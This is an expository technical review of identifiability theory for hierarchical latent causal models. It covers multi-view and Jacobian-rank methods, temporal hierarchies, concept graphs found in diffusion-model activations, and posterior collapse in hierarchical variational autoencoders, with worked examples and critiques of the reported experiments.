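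If $y = z + s$, the vector is $(1, 1)$ everywhere, and the condition fails because raising $z$ and lowering $s$ by the same amount always leaves $y$ unchanged. If $y = z + s + zs$, the vector is $(1+s,\ 1+z)$. It equals $(1,1)$ when both variables are 0, and $(2,1)$ when $z = 0$ and $s = 1$. These two vectors span the plane, so no single nonzero change in $(z, s)$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both states.

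But a trade that varies with the state still could. In the second state, a small rise in $z$ cancels against a fall in $s$ twice as large. The condition therefore has a second half, about the matrix of derivatives linking the true latent variables to the estimated ones. Some constant matrix with zeros in the same places as this one must turn the sensitivity vectors of each observed coordinate into vectors that are zero wherever the estimated model's sensitivities are always zero. Kong and colleagues' explanation of the condition, that the influence of $z$ must change enough across its range, covers only the first half.

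A small example shows how much depends on the second half. Let all latent variables be positive, and let

$$v_1 = (z_1z_2,\ s_1), \qquad v_2 = (z_1/z_2,\ s_2).$$

The two views jointly determine everything, since multiplying their first entries gives $z_1^2$ and dividing them gives $z_2^2$. Both coordinates of $z$ affect both views, and the sensitivity vectors of $z_1z_2$ and $z_1/z_2$ vary enough to meet the first half of the condition. But we can define a different shared part by $\hat z_1\hat z_2 = z_1z_2$ and $\hat z_1/\hat z_2 = s_2$, and treat $z_1/z_2$ as the private part of the second view. This model has the same form and fits the data exactly, but $\hat z$ contains $s_2$, which affects only the second view, and no longer contains $z_1/z_2$.

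The theorem excludes this rival only through the second half of the condition, which refers to the estimated model. So even someone who knew exactly how the data arose could not check the condition without knowing which model training would produce. This is the main weakness of the functional assumptions, and the hierarchical theorem inherits it.

### One variable against all the others

The basis model applies to a hierarchy with one observed variable $x_i$ as $v_1$ and all the others as $v_2$. Observed variables do not affect one another here, so $x_i$ shares with the others only what comes through its parents. The parents are therefore $z$, the noise of $x_i$ is $s_1$, and $s_2$ covers whatever else goes into the other variables. The trained model estimates the parents of $x_i$ up to an invertible function. Repeating the step with these estimates as the observed variables gives the next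 level up.

Kong and colleagues place two conditions on the graph:

1. Each latent variable has at least two pure children.
2. No directed path connects two siblings, meaning variables with a parent in common.

When $x_i$ is a pure child of a latent variable, the first condition ensures that another pure child, or its descendants, remains in $v_2$, so the two views still share the parent. The second condition excludes triangles, as do RLCD's conditions. In an appendix, Kong and colleagues work through one graph with a triangle by combining its two lower variables into a single vector.

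These conditions are unusually weak. A single latent variable must have four neighbours in the rank-based theory and three in the theory based on non-Gaussian noise. Here, plasticity qualifies with only two variables below it, extraversion and openness.

The difference comes from the assumption that no information is lost. Extraversion and openness would together have to determine plasticity and their two noise terms. If each trait is a single number, two numbers would have to determine three, which no differentiable function can do. The traits would need to be vectors with at least three coordinates in total. In general, the lower levels need enough coordinates to store the levels above and all the noise added at each step down.

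### Climbing a graph with a collider

Let $z_1$ cause $z_2$ and $z_3$, which both cause $z_4$. The observed children of $z_2$ are $x_1, x_2, x_3$, those of $z_4$ are $x_4, x_5, x_6$, and those of $z_3$ are $x_7, x_8, x_9$. The algorithm keeps an active set of variables, initially all nine observed ones. Each round has four stages.

1. **Estimate parents.** The algorithm trains the basis model once for each active variable, using that variable as $v_1$. In the first round, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each give an estimate of $z_2$, the next three give estimates of $z_4$, and the last three give estimates of $z_3$.
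2. **Merge duplicates.** If two estimates predict each other perfectly, the algorithm keeps one. Three remain.
3. **Split combined parents.** A variable with several parents gives an estimate that contains them all. This does not happen in the first round, because every observed variable has one parent.
4. **Decide which estimates replace their children.** The algorithm trains the basis model again with the estimate of $z_2$ as $v_1$, leaving $x_1, x_2, x_3$ out of $v_2$. The second view still contains $x_4, x_5, x_6$, which descend from $z_2$ through $z_4$, so the model returns $z_2$ itself. The algorithm concludes that $z_2$ has other descendants in the active set and postpones it. It postpones $z_3$ for the same reason. For $z_4$, the second view contains no descendants, and the model returns only its parents. They cannot predict $z_4$ perfectly because of its noise, so $z_4$ replaces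 its three children.

In the second round, the active set is $x_1, x_2, x_3, z_4, x_7, x_8, x_9$. With $z_4$ as $v_1$, the basis model returns $z_2$ and $z_3$ combined in one vector. That vector predicts the separate estimates of $z_2$ and $z_3$. Neither estimate alone predicts the vector, but together they do. Stage 3 therefore replaces the vector with the pair and records $z_4$ as a child of both. All the children of $z_2$ and $z_3$ are now active, so the pair replaces them in the active set. In the third round, the basis model finds $z_1$, which $z_2$ and $z_3$ share.

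If the algorithm moved $z_2$ up too early, the active set would contain both $z_2$ and its descendants, and the one-against-the-rest step would no longer return parents. Stage 4 prevents this by postponing the move.

### What the theorem leaves open

According to the theorem, the algorithm finds the direction of every arrow and recovers each latent variable up to an invertible map. The claim about directions is surprising because the linear theory requires non-Gaussian noise to identify more than a Markov equivalence class.

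Suppose extraversion affects openness, and each trait has two answers of its own. For any continuous joint distribution of the two traits, we can write either trait as a function of the other and independent noise. Both graphs meet the structural conditions and imply the same distribution of answers, so the data cannot show which trait affects the other. As in the example with products and ratios, the theorem rules out the reversed graph only through the part of the span condition that refers to the estimated model.

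The result for the latent variables is also only block-wise. Kong and colleagues consider this sufficient because they treat each vector as one variable. Separating the coordinates within a vector requires further assumptions, such as sparse connections.

### Simulations, personality and rotated digits

Kong and colleagues first tested the basis model on simulated views built like the earlier example, with the positive parts of $z$ entering one view and the negative parts entering the other. They measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of the variation in $z$ that a flexible regression on $\hat z$ can predict. With two coordinates in each latent part, their method scored 0.93, and a method that assumes each view is invertible on its own scored 0.67. With four coordinates in each, the scores were 0.89 and 0.67.

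The experiment deliberately violates the older method's assumption of separate invertibility, so the gap shows how much relying on that assumption hurts when it is false, not how the methods compare in general. A high $R^2$ shows that $\hat z$ contains $z$, but $\hat z$ could also contain other information. Scatter plots showed little relation between $\hat z$ and $s_1$, but they did not include $s_2$, which leaks into $\hat z$ in the example with products and ratios. Results were good with more than 5,000 cases and stable with more than 10,000.

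In a simulated hierarchy with a collider, $x_3$ has two latent parents, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have only the first, and $x_4$ and $x_5$ have only the second. The next table shows how well the estimate from one variable predicts the estimate from another.

| Prediction | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Between variables with the same single parent | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Between variables with different single parents | 0.53 to 0.57 |
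| From $x_3$ to the others | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| From the others to $x_3$ | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The pattern matches the theorem's prediction, including the asymmetry for $x_3$. However, the algorithm depends on perfect prediction, and none of the scores is close to 1. Kong and colleagues set a threshold for each experiment, such as 0.6 here, after seeing a gap between the high and low scores. Without a clear gap in the data, this approach would not determine the graph.

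The Big Five analysis, which placed the three components of stability close together, used about 19,500 answers to each of thirty questions. It left some questions out of the graph because they did not cluster with any others. In a second analysis, Kong and colleagues randomly split each trait's six questions into two variables with three coordinates each, and the method again paired the variables from the same trait.

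These groupings are reasonable, but the theorem does not explain them, because thirty noisy answers on a five-point scale cannot determine the traits and the noise exactly.

The last test used handwritten digits, with a hierarchy that the researchers built themselves. They took two random crops of each image and applied two random rotations to each crop, which gave four views. Views from the same crop share more information than views from different crops. The estimates predicted each other with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.78 within a crop and 0.42 to 0.53 across crops, so the method grouped the views correctly.

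The number of models to train grows only with the number of variables times the number of levels, but each model is a neural network trained for 20,000 steps. Kong and colleagues describe the algorithm as primarily a "theoretical device" for the proof and do not expect it to suit very large image collections.

### Jacobian rank and differentiable search

In *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models*, Prashant and colleagues remove the most restrictive assumption, that the observed variables determine all the latent variables and noise. Without this assumption, no method can compute a person's exact traits from the answers, so the aim is again to recover the graph. They extend the linear theory's rank constraints to nonlinear models by using the rank of a Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives.

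The connection with covariance ranks is easiest to see through predictions. In a linear model, the best linear prediction of a group of variables $B$ from another group $A$ is $\Sigma_{B,A}\Sigma_{A,A}^{-1}A$ when all means are zero. Its Jacobian is the constant matrix $\Sigma_{B,A}\Sigma_{A,A}^{-1}$, which has the same rank as the covariance block. Now suppose the relations are nonlinear and one latent variable $L$ separates the groups. If the prediction uses $A$ only through a single estimate $m(A)$ of that variable, then $\hat B_i = f_i(m(A))$ and

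$$\frac{\partial \hat B_i}{\partial A_j} = f_i'(m)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_j}.$$

The Jacobian is a column times a row, so its rank is at most 1 even though its entries vary from point to point.

The condition on the prediction can fail. Let $L$ be uniform over a wide range, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be measurements of it with independent noise that is uniform between $-1$ and 1. Unless $L$ is near the ends of its range, its distribution given the measurements is uniform over an interval with centre $m = (a_1+a_2)/2$ and width $w = 2 - |a_1-a_2|$. If $b_1$ equals $L$ plus noise and $b_2$ equals $L^2$ plus noise, their best predictions are $m$ and $m^2 + w^2/12$. Because the second prediction depends on $w$ as well as $m$, the Jacobian generally has rank 2 although there is only one latent variable. With Gaussian noise, the predictions depend on the measurements only through a weighted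 average, so the rank is 1. Inferring the number of latent variables from this kind of Jacobian therefore requires some restriction on the noise or the functions.

Prashant and colleagues also replace the step-by-step search with a differentiable method. A step-by-step search passes errors up the hierarchy, becomes slow with many variables, and may give a result that depends on the order of the tests. Differentiable methods give each possible edge an adjustable weight, so gradient descent can fit the whole graph at once.

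### Hierarchies that change over time

In a time series, earlier and later observations can serve as extra views of the current latent state, as neighbouring token positions might in a text. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses these views to identify several levels of latent variables even when the observations are noisy.

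The model has $L$ levels, $z_t^1$ to $z_t^L$, at each time $t$. Each level depends on its own previous value, the current value of the level above, and noise. Only the lowest level directly affects the observation $x_t$. In climate data, the top level might represent the season and the bottom level daily changes in temperature and wind.

Given the complete latent state at time $t$, the past, present and future observations are independent. Pearl's solution for a hidden binary cause of three answers uses the same structure. Suppose the latent state is $A$ or $B$. In state $A$, the present observation is "yes" with probability 0.9 and the next one with probability 0.8. In state $B$, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. Let $M$ contain the probabilities of the next observation in each state, let $D$ contain those of a present "yes" on its diagonal, and let $W$ contain the probabilities of each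 state given the past. Then

$$P(\text{next, present yes} \mid \text{past}) = MDW, \qquad P(\text{next} \mid \text{past}) = MW.$$

Multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second removes $W$:

$$MDM^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.96 & -0.24\\ 0.14 & 0.34\end{pmatrix}.$$

The data alone determine this matrix. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.4, the probabilities that the present observation is "yes" in the two states. Its eigenvectors, scaled to sum to 1, are $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$, the distributions of the next observation. The only remaining ambiguity is which state to call $A$.

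For continuous variables, linear operators on probability distributions replace the matrices. Li and colleagues assume that the operator from the latent state to the future observations is injective, meaning that different distributions of the state lead to different distributions of future observations. They make a similar assumption about the operator that links future and past observations. Different latent states must also give different distributions of $x_t$. The decomposition then identifies the latent state up to an invertible relabelling of its values. Because of the noise, this determines the model but not the exact state at any particular time.

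Li and colleagues conclude that $L$ levels require $2L+1$ adjacent observations. If each observation and each level has $n$ coordinates, the latent state has $Ln$ coordinates. Matching that number takes $L$ observations from the past, and another $L$ from the future match it again. Adding the present observation gives $2L+1$, so two levels require five observations.

The count is a useful guide, but it doesn't rule out fewer observations being enough. The operators act on distributions, which have infinitely many degrees of freedom whatever the number of coordinates, so an operator from more coordinates to fewer can still be injective. Having $2L+1$ observations is also not sufficient by itself, because injectivity must still be assumed.

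The next step separates the levels. In the model, a level has no direct connection to the previous value of the level above it. If the latent variables also respond in sufficiently varied ways to their earlier values, these missing connections identify each level as a block. To separate the coordinates within a level, Li and colleagues also assume that the coordinates are independent given the level's own past and the level above. They name this assumption as a limitation.

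The method was tested on seven simulated data sets. The score in the table is the average correlation between the true latent coordinates and their best-matching estimates.

| Data set | Li and colleagues | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| B (one level only) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| E | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| F | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| G | 0.77 | 0.61 |

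The method has no advantage on B, which has no hierarchy, and its advantage is largest on G, one of the two data sets Li and colleagues call the most challenging. This fits the theory, though all the hierarchical data sets satisfied the theory's assumptions.

On recordings of human movement, changing a high-level latent variable moved more joints than changing a low-level one. This is weaker evidence because the trained model itself passes each high-level variable's influence through the levels below. The theorem also takes the number of levels and the pattern of arrows between them as given, whereas Kong and colleagues try to discover both.

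## Causal minimality and concept graphs in image generators

In the hierarchies described so far, abstract variables cause more concrete ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (December 2025) reverses this direction, so that a bicycle, for example, is modeled as an effect of its wheels, frame and handlebars. Kong and colleagues prove that sparse connections between wholes and parts can make each concept individually identifiable, and they look for such concepts in the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.

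### A whole as an effect of its parts

Let $V_l$ be the concepts at level $l$, with smaller numbers for more abstract levels. Each level is a function of the more detailed one below it:

$$V_l = g_l(V_{l+1}).$$

The causal arrows run from pixels, through parts such as wheels, to the words of a caption. Each whole acts as a selection variable because its value restricts which combinations of its parts appear in the data.

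Suppose wheels come in three equally common sizes, and two wheels can form a bicycle only if they match. Two wheels picked at random match a third of the time, but the wheels of a bicycle always do. The parts are independent until we condition on the whole, which is a collider.

To generate an image, the model works in the opposite direction. It samples the most abstract visual concepts given the caption, then each more detailed level given the one above, and finally the image. Kong and colleagues match this order to the steps of a diffusion model, following their earlier proposal that noisier steps handle more abstract concepts.

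### Selection compared with top-down causes

Kong and colleagues prefer selection because it coordinates the parts with few arrows. If "bicycle" caused each wheel independently, two-thirds of bicycles would have mismatched wheels. Arrows between the parts would fix this, but six parts may need up to 15 of them, plus six from the whole to the parts. The selection model needs only six.

This comparison leaves out a simpler top-down model. If the whole records the bicycle's size as well as its type, each part can depend on the whole alone, and six arrows are again enough. The whole then needs more states, but the selection model has similar hidden complexity, because its function must specify which of the $3^6 = 729$ combinations of sizes form a bicycle. Counting arrows leaves out the complexity in both models, so it does not show which is simpler.

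Selection can also produce the same data as a common cause. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, give the example of a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. A car starts only if both its battery and its starter work. If one battery in ten is dead and one starter in ten is broken, independently, then 53% of the cars the mechanic sees have a dead battery, 53% have a broken starter, and only 5% have both faults. If the faults were independent among these cars, 28% would have both. Chen and colleagues replace the selection with dependent noise terms for the battery and the starter, and draw this dependence with the same symbol as a hidden common cause. The new model fits the mechanic's data exactly and correctly predicts the effect of a repair.

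The replacement generally gives wrong predictions for interventions on causes of the selection variable, such as charging the battery before the car fails. In the concept hierarchy, every part and pixel is a cause of some selection variable, so the choice between the two models matters most for interventions on parts.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* that data can sometimes reveal selection when the variables are recorded and their time order is known. Suppose a study of healthy living admits people partly for exercising in the morning and partly for eating salad at lunch, and a discount encourages people to buy salad. If only selection connects exercise and salad, exercise is independent of the discount among participants who ate salad. If exercise instead makes people choose salad, salad is a collider, and exercise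 and the discount are dependent among those participants. However, the theorem excludes many graphs, and it concerns recorded variables, whereas the parts in Kong and colleagues' hierarchy are latent.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, makes a weaker claim about the arrows. It draws them in the "identification direction", from details to summaries, while sampling runs from the top down. On this reading, an arrow can show the order of inference without showing what causes what.

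### Two meanings of minimality

In the weaker sense of causal minimality, every arrow in a graph represents some influence. *Shaking the causal tree* (2022) requires each variable to depend on each of its parents given the other parents, and calls an arrow that fails this test "inactive". Faithfulness implies this condition. Zhang and Spirtes (2011), in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition*, argue that the condition generally follows from defining causes by what interventions would change, rather than from an added preference for simplicity.

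The stronger sense of causal minimality, often called frugality, requires the true graph to have the fewest arrows of all graphs that satisfy the Markov condition. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) ranks frugality above the weaker condition, and *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (2013) bases a search method on a closely related assumption.

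In the questionnaire example, let extraversion $E$ and neuroticism $N$ be independent causes of an answer $x$, so the true graph has two arrows. A graph with the arrows $x \to E$, $x \to N$ and $E \to N$ also fits. None of its three arrows is inactive, because $x$ depends on both traits and the traits are dependent given $x$. This graph is therefore minimal in the weaker sense but not in the stronger one.

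Kong and colleagues use the stronger sense of causal minimality, in which the true model is the simplest one that explains the data. They take "simplest" to mean sparse connections for visual concepts and the fewest states for discrete text concepts.

### The four conditions

The theorem for images makes four assumptions about the true model:

1. At every level, a smooth invertible function connects the image to the concepts at that level and independent noise.
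2. The probability density of each level given the one above is smooth.
3. Changes in a whole $z$ affect its $n$ parts $\tilde z$ in sufficiently varied ways. At any value of the parts, there must be $n+1$ values of the whole for which the vectors $\nabla_{\tilde z}\log p(\tilde z \mid z)$ differ in $n$ linearly independent directions.
4. For each part, there is a set of wholes that have only that part in common. This is the sparse connectivity condition, and it is weaker than requiring a pure observed child for each concept.

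To illustrate the third condition, suppose wheel size and frame height are independent Gaussians with variance 1, whose means depend on the type of bicycle. The vector for each type is then its pair of means minus the actual values, so the difference between two types' vectors is the difference between their means. Three types with means $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ satisfy the condition, but three with means $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$ do not, because the two means always change by the same amount.

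The condition also applies to the caption. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so it could have only one visual concept as a part. A caption variable with ten parts needs at least eleven values.

The theorem requires each combination of parts to be compatible with $n+1$ values of the whole, which conflicts with the equation for $V_l$. That equation contains no noise, so the parts determine the whole exactly, and each combination is compatible with only one value. The proof uses only the probabilities of parts given wholes, so the theorem makes sense if selection is noisy.

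For the fourth condition, suppose a cavalry scene contains a knight and a horse, a farm scene contains a horse and a barn, and a raid scene contains a knight and a barn. Any two scenes share exactly one part, so all three parts satisfy the condition even though every scene contains two parts. Without the raid scene, the knight appears only with the horse, and it may not be possible to distinguish the knight from a mixture of the two using the data.

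### The theorem and its proof

If a second model satisfies the first two conditions, gives each whole no more parts than the true model does, and reproduces the distribution of images, then by the theorem each of its concepts, at every level, is an invertible function of exactly one true concept. This is component-wise identifiability, which the same group's 2023 theorem for nonlinear hierarchies did not provide.

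The proof starts at the top, where captions accompany the images. Let $u$ be one or more caption variables, $c$ the $n$ visual concepts connected to them, and $v$ the other concepts at that level, together with noise. Hats mark the second model. If both models give the same distribution of images for each caption, then

$$\log p(c\mid u) + \log p(v) = \log \hat p(\hat c\mid u) + \log \hat p(\hat v) + \log|J|,$$

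where the last term accounts for the change of coordinates between the models. Subtracting the same equation for another caption $u_0$ removes every term that does not depend on the caption. What remains on the right depends only on $\hat c$, so its derivative with respect to any $\hat v_j$ is zero. On the left, this gives

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial \log p(c\mid u)}{\partial c_i} - \frac{\partial \log p(c\mid u_0)}{\partial c_i}\right)\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial \hat v_j} = 0.$$

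By the third condition, $n$ choices of $u$ give $n$ independent equations for the $n$ unknown derivatives $\partial c_i/\partial\hat v_j$. These derivatives must all be zero, so $c$ depends only on $\hat c$. The limit on parts ensures that $\hat c$ has no extra coordinates, and the method recovers $c$ as a block.

The rest of the proof separates the blocks and moves down the hierarchy:

1. Repeating the argument for sets of caption variables shows how many concepts each set affects. If the cavalry and farm variables affect two each and three together, they share one.
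2. The two-view argument from the 2023 theorem recovers what two blocks share. With $k$ for knight, $h$ for horse and $b$ for barn, the blocks might be $(k+h,\ k-h)$ and $(h+b,\ h-b)$. Both reveal $h$, and neither reveals anything else about the other.
3. Once the proof has recovered the top visual concepts, they take the place of the captions in identifying the next level.

The printed proof treats $v$ as independent of $c$. Selection can violate this, since horses and barns become dependent if only some pairs form a farm. The subtraction still works as long as $v$ is independent of the caption given $c$.

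A more important gap is that the theorem assumes only that the two models agree on the distribution of images, while the proof requires them to agree for every caption. The proof therefore supports only a result about captioned images.

The limit on parts also refers to the unknown true model, so nobody can check it directly. But the proof shows that any model that fits must have at least as many concepts per caption variable as the true model. A search for the sparsest model that fits the captioned images could therefore satisfy the limit at this level without knowing the true number.

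### From activations to a concept graph

Kong and colleagues approximate this search in two stages. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they first train separate sparse autoencoders on activations at timesteps 899, 500 and 100, where higher numbers mean more noise. Each autoencoder has 5,120 features and keeps only the ten strongest.

The researchers then code each feature as 1 if it is among the top ten for a sample and 0 if it is not, for 10,000 samples. The PC algorithm uses these codes to connect features across timesteps. In one resulting graph, a feature at timestep 899 covers a cat's whole face, one at 500 covers the centre of the face, and two at 100 cover the eyes and mouth.

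PC suits the theory poorly because it assumes no hidden common causes and no selection, whereas in the theory selection operates at every level. The FCI algorithm allows for both, although Zheng and colleagues note that it leaves much of the selection structure ambiguous.

The coding can also create dependence. Each sample has exactly ten 1s per timestep, so one feature's code can change to 1 only if another's changes to 0. The covariances of a feature's code with all the others at its timestep must therefore sum to minus its own variance, even if the underlying concepts are independent.

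### Coarse and fine features

Two measurements test whether the timesteps correspond to levels. The first is the share of the image where a feature's activation exceeds a threshold, averaged over the strongest features. The second is how much an image changes when the researchers switch off the strongest feature, tested on 10,000 prompts. In the table, LPIPS measures the visible difference between the images before and after the change, and CLIP similarity compares their content, with 1 meaning identical.

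| Timestep | Area, strongest feature | Area, ten strongest | LPIPS after switching off | CLIP similarity after switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 53% | 24% | 0.220 | 0.948 |
| 500 | 30% | 17% | 0.020 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 27% | 15% | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The results support a progression from coarse to fine features, although the areas at timesteps 500 and 100 are similar. The effect of switching features off is harder to interpret because a change at timestep 899 passes through many more denoising steps, which can amplify it. Even an arbitrary change might therefore have a larger effect at that timestep. Comparing against random changes of the same size at each timestep would help to show whether amplification explains the difference.

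Neither measurement tests the arrows. A direct test would change a high-level feature and check whether the features connected to it respond more than unconnected ones at the same timestep.

### How much sparsity

Kong and colleagues also varied the number of features, $K$, that the autoencoder keeps at timestep 500. For 100 generated panda images, they measured how much the areas of different features overlap and what share of the image the features cover together.

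| Features kept | Overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.089 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.235 | 37% |

Ten features gave the best result on both measures, but the overlap with four features was well within the variation between images. With 100 features, the concept graph also became dense and hard to interpret.

The experiment shows that the choice of $K$ affects how readable the features are, but it doesn't test the theorem's sparsity constraint. $K$ limits how many features are active at once, while the constraint limits how many parts each whole has. A feature that is rarely active can still have many connections.

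### Editing images and removing concepts

The researchers steer an image by adding a multiple of a feature's decoded vector to the activations at that feature's timestep, or subtracting it to suppress the feature. When they strengthened the high-level feature for a cup and suppressed the mid-level feature for ice cubes, the model generated a new drink without ice.

They compared three kinds of edit with ordinary text prompts and with an autoencoder used without the hierarchy. The table gives the CLIP similarity between the original and edited images.

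| Edit | Text prompt | Autoencoder without hierarchy | With hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tabby pattern to a cat | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Add mountains | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Replace a rock with a tree stump | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The hierarchical method preserved the most of the original image and matched the requested text at least as well as the alternatives. The text match matters because an edit that changed nothing would score well on similarity to the original. The published table marks lower similarity as better, but its caption treats higher values as better, so the mark is probably a misprint.

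A larger comparison covers nudity removal. The numbers are the percentages of images in which a detector found nudity, on four sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Kong and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 88.1 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| P4D | 98.7 | 0.66 | 1.99 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 2.11 | 0.70 |

The reductions are large, and image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed. But the method is best on only two of the four sets, although the paper's text states that it is best on all four. Seven of the fourteen other methods have identical scores on I2P and UnlearnDiffAtk, to two decimal places, so the comparison may also contain copying errors.

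On Flux, a newer 12-billion-parameter model that generates an image in four steps, steering reduced the rate on Ring-A-Bell from 52% to 7% and on P4D from 27% to 3%. This shows that steering works on a different architecture. But steering suppressed the nudity feature at three of the four steps, so the result gives little support to the idea that each concept belongs to one level.

### What steering can establish

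A feature can be steerable without corresponding to a single concept, since it might mix two, such as extraversion and openness added together. Component-wise identifiability makes the stronger prediction that separately trained models recover the same concepts up to relabelling and rescaling. Kong and colleagues do not report a comparison of separately trained models. Their procedure might fail such a test, given the instability that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

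Steering also does not support the reversed arrows. In the selection model, "cat face" is an effect of the eyes and mouth, and intervening on an effect leaves its causes unchanged. Yet steering the cat-face feature changes the whole face. A top-down model predicts this, and it matches how the generator works, since activations at timestep 899 influence those at 500 and 100. The selection model is consistent with the result only if steering is treated as conditioning on a different whole.

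Kong and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions about an unobserved process may not be directly testable, and take the readable graphs and successful edits as indirect support. Lin and Liu, who audited ten interpretability papers in 2026, make a related criticism, that researchers present the effects of switching features off as causal evidence without stating the assumptions that would justify it. *Beyond the Black Box* does state its assumptions, but its experiments would probably have given similar results even if sparse connectivity were false. Training a diffusion model on captioned images from a known concept graph would be a sharper test, especially if the researchers removed the raid scenes and checked whether the knight and the horse merged.

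## Hierarchical variational autoencoders that leave upper layers unused

A hierarchical variational autoencoder has built-in levels, unlike Stable Diffusion, where researchers have to look for levels of concepts in the activations. The autoencoder's designers specify several layers of latent variables, each generating the one below. But training often leaves the upper layers with little or no information about the data, and the model can still fit well.

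### The training objective

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The decoder generates data $x$ from latent variables $z$, which have a simple distribution $p(z)$ called the prior. The encoder takes $x$ and returns $q(z\mid x)$, an estimate of which latent values could have produced it. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

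The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. In effect, it penalizes the model for the information that $z$ carries about $x$. The objective never exceeds $\log p(x)$, and equals it when the encoder returns the exact distribution of $z$ given $x$.

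With $L$ latent layers, numbered from the bottom, the basic hierarchical model is a chain:

$$p(x, z_1, \dots, z_L) = p(z_L)\,p(z_{L-1}\mid z_L)\cdots p(z_1\mid z_2)\,p(x\mid z_1).$$

*Generative Models* (2026) describes a hierarchical VAE as a stack of ordinary VAEs. Each conditional distribution is usually Gaussian, and a network computes its mean and variance. Many newer models add shortcuts that let each layer, and $x$, depend on all the layers above.

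### Why the lowest layer can be enough

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, rewrite the objective, averaged over the data, as

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p\big) - H(p_{\text{data}}).$$

The last term, the entropy of the data, is fixed, so the objective reaches its maximum only when the encoder is exact and the model reproduces the data distribution. At that maximum, we can start from any $x$ and alternate between sampling $z_1$ from $q(z_1\mid x)$ and sampling a new $x$ from $p(x\mid z_1)$, without using $z_2$ or any higher layer. Both steps use exact conditional distributions of one joint distribution, so this is Gibbs sampling, and the values of $x$ converge to the data distribution as long as the procedure is ergodic, meaning roughly that it can move between all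 parts of the data.

For example, let plasticity $P$ have variance 1, let extraversion be $E = aP$ plus noise of variance $1-a^2$, and let an answer be $x = E$ plus noise of variance 1. All the terms are Gaussian. Whatever the value of $a$, $E$ has variance 1 and $x$ has variance 2. Given $x$, extraversion has mean $x/2$ and variance $\tfrac12$, so one round of sampling produces

$$x' = \tfrac12 x + \text{noise of variance } \tfrac32.$$

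The variance $v$ converges to the solution of $v = v/4 + \tfrac32$, which is $v = 2$, the variance in the data. The procedure does not use plasticity. If the answer had no noise of its own, $x'$ would always equal $x$, and the procedure would keep repeating its starting point. The ergodicity condition excludes such cases.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a three-layer model. Samples that used only the bottom layer looked about as good as samples from the whole model.

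Their result shows that the upper layers are redundant, not that they carry no information. In the example, the result holds even for $a = 0.9$, when plasticity strongly affects extraversion. In the models they trained, varying the top layer's noise produced almost all the variation in the images, while the lower layers made only minor changes. The top layer was therefore heavily used, although they found no notable hierarchy of features.

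In *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, Child (2020) replies that the lowest layer of an image model may have thousands of variables, so Gibbs sampling could take unacceptably long, and that training may not reach the global maximum in practice. These are good reasons to keep the upper layers for generating images, but they do not show that a model that fits the data well has the right content in those layers.

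Zhao and colleagues also argue that the decoder's form limits what the layers can represent. At the maximum of the training objective, the encoder's distribution of a lower layer given the upper ones must equal the decoder's, which is usually a Gaussian and so has a single peak. But parts of objects in the same category often come in distinct types, such as upright and floppy ears in dogs. If the top layer represented "dog" and the next layer represented ear shape, a single Gaussian would fit the two types of ear poorly.

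### Collapse of a whole layer

Posterior collapse occurs when the encoder's distribution of a latent variable matches the prior, so the variable carries no information about the data. To detect it in a single layer, split the KL term. If the encoder works from the top layer down, as in most recent models, the term becomes

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_l\mid z_{l+1},\dots,z_L,x)\,\|\,p(z_l\mid z_{l+1},\dots,z_L)\big).$$

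Layer $l$ has collapsed when its term is zero, which means that, given the layers above, the encoder's distribution over $z_l$ does not depend on $x$.

In the personality example with an exact encoder, the average terms depend on $a$. They are measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Strength of the arrow from $P$ to $E$ | KL term for $P$ | KL term for $E$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.9$ | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
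| $a = 0$ | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two models give the same distribution of answers and the same value of the objective, but plasticity has collapsed in the second. Training would therefore not favor the first model, even if that model had generated the data.

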